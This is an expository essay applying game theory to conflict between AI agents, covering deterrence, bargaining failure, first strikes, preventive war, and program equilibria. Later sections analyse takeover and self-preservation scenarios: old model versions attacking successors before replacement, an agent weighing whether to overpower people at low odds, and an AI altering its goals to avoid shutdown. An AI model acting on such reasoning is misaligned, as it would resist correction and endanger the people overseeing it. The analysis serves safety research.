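B's plan to answer one raid by raiding forever is a strategy called grim trigger. Under tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, an agent starts peacefully and then copies what the other agent did in the previous period. Fearon gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each would shoot one down in return. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval*, a study of cooperation among language-model agents, that tit-for-tat did particularly well in political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

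A threat deters only if the victim is willing to carry it out. Under grim trigger the victim is willing, because once each agent expects the other to raid in every period, it gets 1 by raiding and 0 by holding back. Neither agent can do better by stopping, so permanent war is an equilibrium and the threat of it is credible.

The threat of tit-for-tat retaliation is usually not credible. Suppose that A raids B once, and that both then follow tit-for-tat. Because each copies the other's last move, B raids in the next period while A holds back, then A raids while B holds back, and so on. Starting with its own raid, B gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which averages 2.5 per period. If B had let the first raid pass, both agents would have returned to peace and B would have got 3 in every period. Tit-for-tat deters A only if δ is at least 2/3, but B prefers to retaliate only if δ is at most 2/3. If δ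 is above 2/3 for both agents, A can expect B to overlook the raid.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) uses punishments of limited length to give a victim reason to retaliate even when retaliating hurts it. After an attack, the two sides hold each other's payoffs down for a fixed number of periods and then return to peace. If either side breaks off early, the punishment starts over. The victim accepts the losses from retaliating because peace resumes only after the full punishment.

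This arrangement matters most when retaliating leaves the retaliator worse off. For example, B might have to use a secret flaw in A's software, which A would then repair. Someone could threaten to punish B if it fails to retaliate, but someone must be willing to impose that punishment too. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher gets −2 in each period of a punishment and its target gets 0. The punisher must therefore fear a longer punishment than the one it is imposing, whoever imposes that one must fear a still longer one, and so on. When players discount the future, lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to the threat, so the chain of threats cannot continue indefinitely.

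### What the folk theorem does and does not show

The folk theorem describes which outcomes such threats can sustain. If the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more than its reservation value on average can be an equilibrium. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the raiding game this is 1, because an agent under constant attack can still raid back.

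Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, in all two-player games, this is true of subgame-perfect equilibria, in which every threat is worth carrying out. For games with three or more players, they add a condition that ensures players can reward those who carry out a punishment.

The theorem shows that self-interested agents can live in peace with no authority above them, but not that they will, because the raiding game has other equilibria besides peace in every period. In one, A raids B every third period and B puts up with it, but B would go to war for good if A raided more often. At δ = 0.9, neither agent can gain by deviating. A averages about 3.7 a period and B about 2, more than the 1 B would get from permanent war. Constant raiding by both sides is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are.

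So we can't predict what two AI agents would do from their patience alone, because their choices also depend on what each expects of the other. *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation* warns that the theory of infinitely repeated games may have little predictive power, partly because its predictions are the same whether or not the players can communicate. Communication could well determine which equilibrium two agents reach, since an agent that can announce which acts it will treat as an attack is less likely to be misunderstood.

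### What mistakes cost

If nobody makes mistakes, a harsh threat does no harm, because nobody ever carries it out. But B's monitoring software might mistake an ordinary crash for a raid. Baliga and Sjöström mention the equivalent danger between states, that a country fires its missiles because a faulty warning system has convinced it that a war has begun.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a false alarm in each period and δ is 0.99. Unbroken peace would be worth 300 to each agent, and permanent war would be worth 100. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends the peace for good, usually within about fifty periods, so the relationship is worth only about 167 to each agent. If the agents fight for two periods after each alarm and then make peace, the relationship is worth about 292.

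Two periods of fighting are enough to deter a deliberate raid, since A gains 2 from the raid and then loses 2 in each of the next two periods. One period would fall just short, because A discounts the later loss. But two periods leave little margin. If a raid were worth 8 to A instead of 5, A would still come out ahead after two periods of fighting, and B would have to retaliate for three.

Tit-for-tat limits the damage better than grim trigger, but if both agents follow it, one false alarm starts the alternating raids described above, which continue until another mistake happens to stop them. The outcome also depends on whether both sides know about the mistake. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, conclude that public misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation and private ones to conflict. AI agents might therefore benefit from shared logs that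 let both check whether a crash was an attack.

### A known last period

The threat of retaliation can deter an attack only if there may be a later chance to retaliate. Suppose A and B know that they will meet for exactly 100 weeks. In week 100, neither has any later payoff to lose, so both raid. In week 99, each knows that the other will raid in week 100 whatever happens, so restraint brings no reward and both raid. The same reasoning applies to week 98, and so on back to the first week. This reasoning, called backward induction, rules out peace in every week of this game, even if δ is 1.

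A known retirement date is therefore worse for peace than a constant risk of retirement. If A's operators have a 1% chance of retiring it each week, A will last 100 weeks on average, but in every week it still has a future to protect. If they announce that they will retire it at the end of week 100, it has no future to protect in that final week. Tewolde and colleagues call it crucial for cooperation that rational players do not know when the repeated game will end.

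In practice, people often cooperate even when they know when the game will end. Fudenberg and Maskin, following other economists, attribute this to slight doubt about the other player. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B is committed to grim trigger, even when following it is against B's own interest. Suppose also that A does not discount the future and that 50 weeks remain.

- If A raids now, it can get at most 5 this week and 1 in each of the other 49, or 54 in total.
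- If A stays peaceful for as long as B does, it gets 150 if B is committed. If B is not, A gets at least 49, even if B raids immediately. On average it gets at least 0.05 × 150 + 0.95 × 49 = 54.05.

A therefore keeps the peace while at least 50 weeks remain, and so does B if it has the same doubt about A. If they will meet for 500 weeks, they are peaceful for at least the first 451. However, Fudenberg and Maskin also show that assuming different kinds of commitment, each with a very small probability, can produce nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows, so the outcome is no easier to predict.

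In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that either ended at random or had a fixed length. The prospect of further play significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and the effect closely matched the theory. Tingley points out in *The Dark Side of the Future* that the random games had the same average length as the fixed ones, so the difference came from the chance of continuing, not the number of rounds.

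### When a longer future makes conflict worse

When the gains from an attack last, a longer future makes attacking more attractive, as in the earlier data-centre example. This can happen even when the two sides are equally strong.

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, two agents dispute a prize that yields 100 every period. As long as both survive, each must spend 30 a period on arms. If they split the prize, each is left with 20 a period. A war destroys 30 once and eliminates the loser, so the winner then gets the full 100 every period without having to arm. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth an average of 5 to each in the first period and 50 in every later one.

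War costs the pair 30 at the start and saves them 60 in arms in each later period. Both therefore prefer it to an armed peace if 60δ/(1 − δ) is more than 30, which holds when δ is above 1/3. The bargaining range described earlier disappears because the two sides have to keep spending on arms to maintain peace. They would do better still if they both disarmed, but neither can trust the other to do so, and an agent that has been eliminated can't punish the other for cheating. AI agents would be in this position if they had to keep spending heavily on defences against each other.

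McBride and Skaperdas had 72 students make this choice for money. They described it in neutral language, and a war took place if either student in a pair wanted one. The students chose war 27% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 63% when the chance was 0.5, and 66% when it was 0.75. They could neither disarm nor bargain over the split. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to these incentives, but it is not good evidence that real rivals often face them.

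Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found that conflict can waste more resources when agents value the future more. In their model, the waste also increases when the agents' resources can grow faster, which could matter for AI systems if their computing power grows quickly. However, the agents cannot settle, so the model covers how much rivals spend on fighting but not whether they could have avoided it.

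When power is shifting, a patient agent can also be more dangerous than an impatient one. Suppose that A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, that the winner of a war would keep the whole prize permanently, and that fighting would cost B 0.2. A's chance of winning, p, is 0.3 now but will be 0.7 from the next period on. If B is patient (δ = 0.7), fighting now is worth 0.7/0.3 − 0.2, or about 2.13, to B. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize for one period, and after that A will concede only what B could expect from a war it would probably lose. Peace is then worth at most 1.56 to B, so B fights. If B is impatient (δ = 0.3), fighting is worth only 0.8 and peace up to 1.07, so B would accept some peace terms.

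Tingley tested this model, which comes from Fearon's 1995 paper, with 36 students at each of these two values of δ. After some experience with the game, students who faced the stronger future rival rejected 63% of first offers when δ was 0.7 and 51% when it was 0.3. The difference is in the predicted direction but only weakly significant (p = 0.08). In theory, there should have been no rejections when δ was 0.3, so something other than the power shift must explain most of the fighting.

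Patience can also make it harder to agree on terms. With δ = 0.6, the two agents in the raiding game could enforce any division that gave each of them between 2.6 and 3.4 of the six units. With δ = 0.9, they could enforce any division that gave each a share from 1.4 to 4.6. A longer future gives them more peace agreements to choose from and makes the difference between a good one and a bad one last longer.

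Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which two sides each hold out for their preferred deal until one gives in. Suppose A's preferred deal gives A 0.7 and B 0.3 in each period, B's preferred deal reverses those shares, and each side loses 0.1 per period while they disagree. In the equilibria where neither side gives in at once, the standoff lasts 0.5/r periods on average, where r is the rate at which both sides discount the future. This average is five periods when r = 0.1 (a δ of about 0.9) and fifty when r = 0.01 (a δ of about 0.99).

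Patient agents also mind waiting less, so the longer standoff is not as wasteful as its length suggests. In this example, the delay reduces the agreement's value to the two sides by a third on average at either rate, not counting what they lose while they disagree. But if they fight or threaten each other in the meantime, there is more time for an accident in fifty periods than in five.

Fearon's model allows only two possible deals. He defends this partly by arguing that a government may need to win over many agencies and interest groups before it can make a new offer. AI agents might be able to produce and compare thousands of offers with little effort, so they would be less likely to deadlock over two.

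## When does fear of being attacked lead an AI system to strike first?

In the bargaining model, A's chance of winning, p, is the same whoever starts the war, which may be wrong for AI agents. An agent that strikes first can choose the moment, exploit a flaw before the victim repairs it, and disable the machines the victim would have used to hit back. A first-strike advantage is the increase in an agent's chance of winning from attacking first.

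Let p_f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and p_s its chance if B does. A leaves a division alone only if its share x is at least p_f − c_A, which is what it expects from striking first. B expects 1 − p_s − c_B from striking first, so B leaves the division alone only if x is at most p_s + c_B. A division that satisfies both exists only if

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B.

In the data-centre example, war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15. If p_f is 0.8 and p_s is 0.6, A needs a share of at least 0.7 and B will concede up to 0.75, so any division that gives A between 0.7 and 0.75 can keep the peace. If p_s is 0.5 instead, A still needs 0.7 but B will concede only 0.65, so at least one of them does better by attacking under any division.

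As Fearon points out, there are still bargains that both sides prefer to fighting, because they cannot both strike first. If both attacked at once and A won with probability 0.65, A would expect 0.55 and B 0.2, so both would be better off with a 70 to 30 split. But B could get 0.35 by striking first, which is more than its 0.3 share under that split. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot each other in the back. Repeating the game does not help because, as explained earlier, a side destroyed by the first strike cannot retaliate.

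A first-strike advantage can close the range of peaceful settlements only if striking first improves a side's odds of winning. If a side just loses less by attacking than by defending, the range shrinks but does not close, because each side still loses something by attacking. Fearon also considers weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. These may even make war rarer, since a side that cares mainly about survival has more to fear from any war.

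Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every settlement. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but he finds none who reasoned that one side would always want to attack however they settled their disputes. They had, after all, been living in peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. In the example with p_f = 0.8 and p_s = 0.6, the range is 0.05 wide instead of 0.25, so if A overrates its chances by 0.06, no division is acceptable to both.

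AI agents may not have a long peace under the same technology to reassure them. If A discovers a flaw in B's software, p_f may jump overnight without any change that B can observe. A loses the advantage once B repairs the flaw, so A has a reason to attack soon. And A can't use the flaw to bargain for better terms without warning B that it exists. According to Fearon, Japan faced the same difficulty before its 1904 war with Russia, because it could not explain to Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

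The costs of war may change along with the odds of winning. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) extends a model of war so that costs depend on how the fighting goes instead of being fixed beforehand. If a surprise attack could end a war between AI agents in minutes, the advantage of striking first (p_f − p_s) would be large and the total cost of war (c_A + c_B) would probably be small, which is the worst combination for peace.

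### When each side fears that the other will attack

Peace can also fail when a stable division does exist. Return to the case where p_f is 0.8 and p_s is 0.6, and suppose that A wins with probability 0.7 if both attack at once. A holds 0.72 of the data centre, which is inside the range. Each agent then decides whether to attack without knowing what the other has decided:

| | B waits | B attacks |
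|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 0.72, B gets 0.28 | A gets 0.50, B gets 0.25 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 0.70, B gets 0.05 | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.15 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. In one Nash equilibrium both wait, and in the other both attack.

A loses 0.02 if it attacks when B would have stayed peaceful, but 0.1 if it waits and B attacks. A therefore does better by attacking if it estimates the chance that B will attack at more than about 17%. B's threshold is about 23%.

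Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), called the resulting danger the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder and a burglar who meet at night, both armed. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The same can happen in the game in the table. Suppose B is peaceful, but A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is an agent that always attacks. That is above A's threshold, so A attacks. If B knows about A's doubt, it expects the attack and strikes too, even though it knows that both would have preferred peace.

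Game theorists use risk dominance, a concept from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, to compare how well equilibria withstand such doubts. For each equilibrium, they calculate how much each player would lose by being the only one to depart from it, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the table, the product is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006 for peace and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for war, so war is risk-dominant even though both agents prefer peace.

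If the odds in a simultaneous attack lie halfway between p_f and p_s, and the agents choose the division that makes peace most secure, peace is risk-dominant only when p_f − p_s is less than half of c_A + c_B. In the example, peace is possible up to a first-strike advantage of 0.25 but is the safer choice only up to 0.125.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this danger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers the existence of a worse equilibrium at best a weak explanation of war without a convincing theory of why the players would end up there. Fearon finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate on peace if coordination were the only problem, because they could simply talk. But talking may not be enough. In the table, A does better if B waits, whether A plans to wait or to attack. A would therefore promise peace in either case, so B learns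 nothing from the promise. Communication helps more if an agent can show what it is doing, for example by letting its rival watch the systems it would need for an attack.

### Weapons that deter and weapons that provoke

An agent that fears attack will usually try to protect itself, which can make its rival less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence and when others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

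AI agents may have trouble with the second condition. An agent that searches common software for flaws to repair its own copy also learns how to break into everyone else's. Suppose that A, with no plan to attack, acquires tools that raise its chance of winning by 0.1 no matter who strikes first. The range moves from 0.70–0.75 to 0.80–0.85, and A will no longer accept its old share of 0.72. If A had instead acquired a defence that helps only when B strikes first, only p_s would have risen, and the range would have widened.

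Heavy arms on both sides can deter war because an attack then harms both of them more. In the model in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010), by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, more weapons always make peace easier if both sides know exactly what the situation is. If the two sides have slightly different information, so that neither can be certain what the other will do, more weapons can make peace either easier or harder.

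The reason is that weapons affect two motives for attacking. They make it less tempting to attack a rival that is waiting, but they can also make it worse to wait while the rival attacks. With made-up payoffs for two equally armed agents:

| Weapons on each side | Both wait | Attack a waiting rival | Both attack | Wait and suffer an attack | Attack if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
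| **Few** | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 71% |
| **More, but vulnerable to surprise** | 3 | 2 | 0 | −4 | 20% |
| **Many, and able to survive surprise** | 3 | −10 | −10 | −11 | 93% |

Attacking a peaceful rival becomes less attractive with each row down the table, but the middle row is the most dangerous because an agent there has the most to lose by waiting, relative to what it loses by attacking. AI agents might be in the middle row if they had stockpiled undisclosed flaws in each other's software. Keeping independent copies that can still retaliate after a surprise attack would bring them closer to the last row.

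Chassang and Padró i Miquel also found that unequal strength can make peace more likely under uncertainty. A much stronger agent has little to fear from a surprise attack, so its weaker rival has less reason to worry that the stronger one will attack out of fear.

### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

A preventive war is one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later, as the patient agent did in the earlier example of shifting power. Such a war can happen even when striking first gives no advantage and neither side is mistaken about who is stronger.

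As in that example, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. This time A is the declining side. It wins a war with probability p_1 if it fights in this period and only p_2 if it fights later. Two further assumptions are that war reduces A's payoff by c_A in this period and every later one, as it would if fighting permanently damaged the prize, and that once B is stronger, it offers A only what A could get by fighting.

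If A fights now, it expects (p_1 − c_A)/(1 − δ) in total. If it waits, B can give it at most the whole prize in this period, followed by p_2 − c_A in each later one. That is worth 1 + δ(p_2 − c_A)/(1 − δ). Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and rearranging, A does better by fighting if

δ(p_1 − p_2) > (1 − δ)(1 − p_1 + c_A).

With δ = 0.9, p_1 = 0.7 and c_A = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.04 and war is worth 6 to A. If p_2 is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.36, and A attacks because the best peace B can credibly offer is worth only 2.8. If p_2 is 0.68, the left-hand side is 0.018, and peace is possible because B can credibly offer A up to 6.22.

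Fearon stresses that A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. B cannot commit to not using its later advantage, which is the commitment problem described earlier. Fearon notes that A also cannot commit to fighting later instead of giving in to B's demands. If it could, B's growing strength would bring B no better terms, and A would have no reason to fight now.

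The assumption that B dictates the later terms makes war much more likely. In the example, A attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 0.66. If A could instead claim everything that peace saves, it would get p_2 + c_B in each later period. With c_B = 0.15, it would then attack only if its chance were going to fall below about 0.41. A fall from 0.7 to 0.5 therefore leads to war if B dictates the later terms, but not if A does. In Powell's general version of the condition, bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount left over after each side gets what it could secure by fighting.

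Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. A drop in A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.3 leads to war if it happens in one step, but if it happened in forty steps of 0.01, B could compensate A at each step and they would never fight.

Powell argues that a first-strike advantage works in the same way. When an agent bargains instead of attacking, it gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the agent's position worsens at once from p_f to p_s. He finds the same mechanism in disputes over sources of power. Fearon's example is Finland in 1939, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more.

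Such disputes need not lead to war if the parties can transfer power in small amounts. One AI agent could hand over processors to another one at a time, and the two could renegotiate as they went. An administrator's password or an off-switch is harder to hand over, because whoever receives it becomes much stronger all at once. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize, such a transfer leads to war only if it greatly raises the recipient's chance of winning, by at least 0.25 if war destroys 20% of the prize.

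A rising agent can also make itself safer by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon points to the old European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some too. An AI agent about to become much more capable might likewise share the improvement with a rival that would otherwise attack.

### AI systems that improve at different speeds

AI development could shift power faster than states have had to deal with. The preventive argument applies both to a leader whose lead is shrinking, as in the example above, and to a laggard that is falling further behind. If A's chance of winning is only 0.3 and about to fall to 0.1, the condition still holds, and A would start a war that it would probably lose.

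The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study a race of this kind. They ask whether one powerful AI system will eliminate its rivals or several will survive, which they call the polarity problem. In their basic model, the first system to become capable enough prepares an attack. A second system reaches the same stage after some lag and prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time.

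If the second system lags by 15 days and needs 3 days to build its defence, it will be ready before a 30-day attack is finished. If it lags by 60 days and an attack takes 6, the attack will be over before the second system can start on its defence. The attacker has the advantage in this model because the defender starts late and still has to build its defence. The time the systems take to become capable makes no difference if it is the same for both.

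Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on computer security research to argue that attack may well be faster than defence, at least when neither side invests much. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten at random, the defender will almost certainly miss some that the attacker finds. But if the defender finds and repairs all 100, the attacker has none left to exploit. More investment may therefore eventually favour defence.

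A leader that could win still has to decide whether an attack is worth the risk. Suppose victory is worth 1 to it and leaving its rival alone is worth 0.6. If a failed attack would leave it with 0.5, it attacks whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If failure would destroy it, leaving it with 0, it needs a chance above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

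Uncertainty can also restrain the systems. A system that does not know whether it is ahead may still be preparing an attack when its rival attacks, so it has more reason to spend its time on defence. Having many rivals has a similar effect, because a system with an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of defeating them all.

Bargaining theory suggests the opposite, since uncertainty about relative strength makes it harder to agree on a settlement. The two conclusions differ because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems do not bargain. They defend this by arguing that a leader would still gain from attacking after extracting concessions, so the laggard has no reason to make any. But if trade or the costs of fighting make peace worth more to the leader than an attack, the leader has a reason to keep the bargain, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein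 accept that large gains from trade could have this effect.

### New versions as threats to old ones

An AI system's rivals can include newer systems from its own developer. When a company replaces a system with a new version that has different goals, the old version may gain nothing it wants if the new one succeeds. By this argument, each new system threatens the ones before it and gives them a reason to act while they still can.

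The preventive-war model shows how strong that reason could be. If the old version expects to get nothing after this period, waiting is worth at most 1 to it. With δ = 0.9 and c_A = 0.1, war is then worth more than waiting if the old version's chance of winning is above 20%. This threshold depends on how different the new version is. If each period of the successor's rule is worth half as much to the old version as holding the whole prize itself, the threshold rises to 65%. Small changes between versions are therefore safer than large ones, if the old version cares at all about what happens after its retirement.

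An agent might attack even at very poor odds if its rivals multiply faster than it improves. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of overpowering people, and this chance grows by half every year. Suppose also that the number of AI systems doubles every year and that each is equally likely to win the struggle that follows. The agent's chance of winning overall then falls by a quarter every year, so if it is ever going to attack, it should do so at once.

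An agent that attacks risks being destroyed if it fails, and an attack with a 2% chance of success fails 49 times out of 50. A failed attack also reveals the agent's aims and methods to people and other AI systems, who can then repair the flaws it used and shut it down. Attacking may therefore be a mistake even at the best available time, and an agent that gets anything of value from peace would usually do better not to attack at all.

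But this reply is weakest for an agent that expects to be shut down anyway. Developers could strengthen it by giving old versions a future they would lose by attacking. If a retired version expected a payoff of 0.3 in every later period, perhaps because its developers promised to keep it running on a few machines, it would need a 47% chance of winning to justify an attack, instead of 20%. This would work only if the retired version believed the promise.

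### Showing restraint

A rising power faces the same difficulty, since it has to convince its rivals that it will not use its strength against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) models how it might do so. The players are states, not AI systems. One state, in practice the United States, is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. Its rival does not know whether it is restrained or aggressive, and can either start a preventive war now or wait and risk domination later.

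The leading state first chooses a costly signal of restraint. If the signal brings the same loss whatever the state does later, the rival learns nothing from it, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. An aggressive state would send the same signal, wait until it was dominant and then attack.

A state can make its promise not to attack credible if breaking it would bring a penalty at least as large as what an aggressive state would gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough, since other states may have little power to punish a dominant one. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They concede that the amount at stake might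 have to be enormous, and that the United States could try to take the chips back by force, although it would then have to strike two targets at once.

Intentions can also change. If a preventive war would harm the rival a fifth as much as being dominated would, the rival waits only while it thinks there is at most a 20% chance that a restrained state will turn aggressive and dominate it. Patell and Guest say that even a promise backed by penalties can fail this way. In their model, though, a penalty large enough to deter an aggressive state would also deter one that became aggressive later. The promise fails only if the new leaders want domination too much for the existing penalty to deter them.

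Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the leading state will get one. Weaker assurances may then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

Retraining could change an AI agent's intentions more abruptly than an election changes a state's. An agent might be able to make a more binding promise than a state can, for instance by opening its code to inspection, but the promise would also have to cover its successors. Patell and Guest raise this problem for technical guarantees on AI systems, noting that a system that cannot help to attack a rival might still help to build another system that can.

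## Can AI systems settle disputes that people would fight over?

Optimists about AI argue that sufficiently rational agents would never fight. They would instead estimate each side's chance of winning and divide the prize in that proportion, as in the earlier 70 to 30 split of the data centre.

This argument assumes more than agreement about p, A's chance of winning. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine costly conflict, meaning fighting that leaves every party worse off than some settlement they could have had. Leaving aside a few cases they consider implausible, they argue that rational agents end up in such conflict only through three of the causes listed earlier: private information that they can't or won't disclose, an inability to commit to a peaceful settlement, and miscoordination.

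AI agents may be much better than people at disclosing information and making binding commitments. It is less clear whether they would be better at coordinating.

### Gambling on what the other side will accept

Suppose A and B agree that p is 0.7 and that war would subtract 0.1 from A's payoff. War would subtract either 0.05 or 0.25 from B's payoff, and only B knows which. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

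If B's cost is low, it expects 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 from war and will concede up to 0.75. If its cost is high, it expects only 0.05 and will concede up to 0.95. A can play safe and demand 0.75, which B accepts in either case. Or it can demand 0.95, which it gets if B's cost is high. If B's cost is low, B fights, and A expects 0.6. If q is the probability that B's cost is high, the tough demand is better for A when

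0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.75,

that is, when q is above 3/7, or about 43%.

With q = 0.5, A expects 0.775 from the tough demand, so it takes the gamble, and war follows half the time. Neither side has miscalculated. A knowingly risks a war it would rather avoid because it gains 0.2 if B gives in and loses 0.15 if B fights. A higher cost of war would make A more careful. If war cost A 0.3 instead of 0.1, A would gamble only if q were above about 0.64.

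B can't prevent the war by announcing that its cost is low. It would make the same announcement if its cost were high, because if A believed the announcement, A would leave B 0.25 of the data centre instead of 0.05. A therefore learns nothing from the announcement.

Suppose instead that B can prove its cost, and that A offers to demand only 0.74 if B proves that its cost is low. A low-cost B then provides the proof, because it gets 0.26 instead of 0.25. If B offers no proof, A can infer that its cost is high and demand 0.95, which B accepts. A learns B's cost in both cases, even though a high-cost B discloses nothing, and there is no war. Economists call this unravelling, and Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that the mere possibility of verifiable disclosure is often enough to prevent this kind of waste.

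### Proving strength without revealing a weakness

Di Giovanni and Clifton also describe a case where the option to disclose does not help. One country does not know whether its rival's army is strong or weak. The rival could invite inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. A strong rival therefore refuses inspection, and if the first country thinks the rival is probably weak, it makes a demand that leads to war.

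The same thing can happen in the data centre. Suppose that B can prove its low cost only by opening its systems to A, which would show A which of B's two access points is unguarded. If A attacked that point, A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.1, whether or not they had settled the main dispute. A would lose 0.08 by attacking the guarded point, so it would not attack without knowing which point was which. After an inspection, B would get 0.26 from the settlement and lose 0.1 to the attack, leaving it with 0.16. B does better by keeping its systems closed and fighting, which gives it 0.25. A could promise not to use what it learned, but after the inspection it would gain 0.05 by breaking the promise.

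Di Giovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. Each agent hands its decisions to a device that can examine the other agent's device before revealing anything. B's device opens B's systems only if A's device is bound to demand 0.74 and not to use the access points. Otherwise, B's device discloses nothing and fights. A therefore gets 0.74 if it submits the device B requires, and an average of 0.6 from war if it doesn't.

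Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem for such devices, under which every settlement that wastes nothing and gives each agent at least its reservation value can be an equilibrium. They present this as an upper bound on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the necessary abilities.

More concretely, Clifton and colleagues suggest that two agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information needed for a bargain. In the example, the copies would report B's cost of war but nothing about its access points. A government can't do this with its generals, because they would remember what they saw on an inspection. But A and B would still need to run the copies on a machine that neither could secretly read, and each would need to know that the copy it inspected matched the original.

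### Programs that read each other

Conditional disclosure relies on agents that can make binding commitments and verify each other's. The simplest model of this ability is a program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium in 2004 for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the basic idea to a 1984 paper.

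In the raiding game described earlier, each agent gets 3 if neither raids and 1 if both do, while a lone raider gets 5 and its victim gets 0. The agents play only once, so neither can retaliate later. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, leave the other agent alone. Otherwise, raid it."

Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match and holds back, so both agents get 3. If B had submitted a program that always raids, A's program would have found a mismatch and raided too, and B would have got 1. A program that never raids would also have failed to match, and B would have got 0. So neither agent can do better than submitting the matching program. The prisoner's dilemma disappears because A's restraint now depends on B's, and A can't change its decision after B has committed.

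The arrangement is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing one comment, which has no effect on what the program does, is enough to make the other program defect. Independently developed AI agents would never have identical code, so they would need to respond to what a program does instead of its text.

One way for two programs to avoid a fight is for each to search for a proof that the other will hold back, and to hold back only if it finds one. This can work even though each program's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Let the statement be that both programs hold back. If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and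 hold back, so it would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs hold back. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses this kind of logic to build programs that cooperate without identical code and never cooperate with a program that defects.

Program games have peaceful equilibria but do not guarantee peace. Two programs that always raid are also in equilibrium, since neither agent could gain by submitting a different program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium of the program game when the programs play it unconditionally.

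Reading an AI agent's code may also reveal very little. The code of a language-model agent is mostly billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can yet prove from those numbers how the agent would act in a war. Even if B could interpret A's numbers, B would still have to check that A would run the program it had shown.

### Changing goals or building a joint successor

An agent can also bind itself by changing what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an AI that wants only to make paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. A promise to look after their interests would be worthless, because the AI would break it once it no longer feared them. So it changes its goals to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if it kept its original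 goal. The programmers then leave it running. This works only if they can observe the AI's goals at least in part, since otherwise the AI could pretend to have changed them.

Two agents could do something similar by building a joint successor, a new AI system whose goal is to act according to their treaty. Clifton and colleagues call this a value handshake. If A and B both handed the data centre to a successor built to spend 70% of its capacity on A's projects and 30% on B's, neither would have to trust the other afterwards. They would still have to build a successor that reliably kept to the treaty, and each would have to hand over control without giving the other a chance to attack first.

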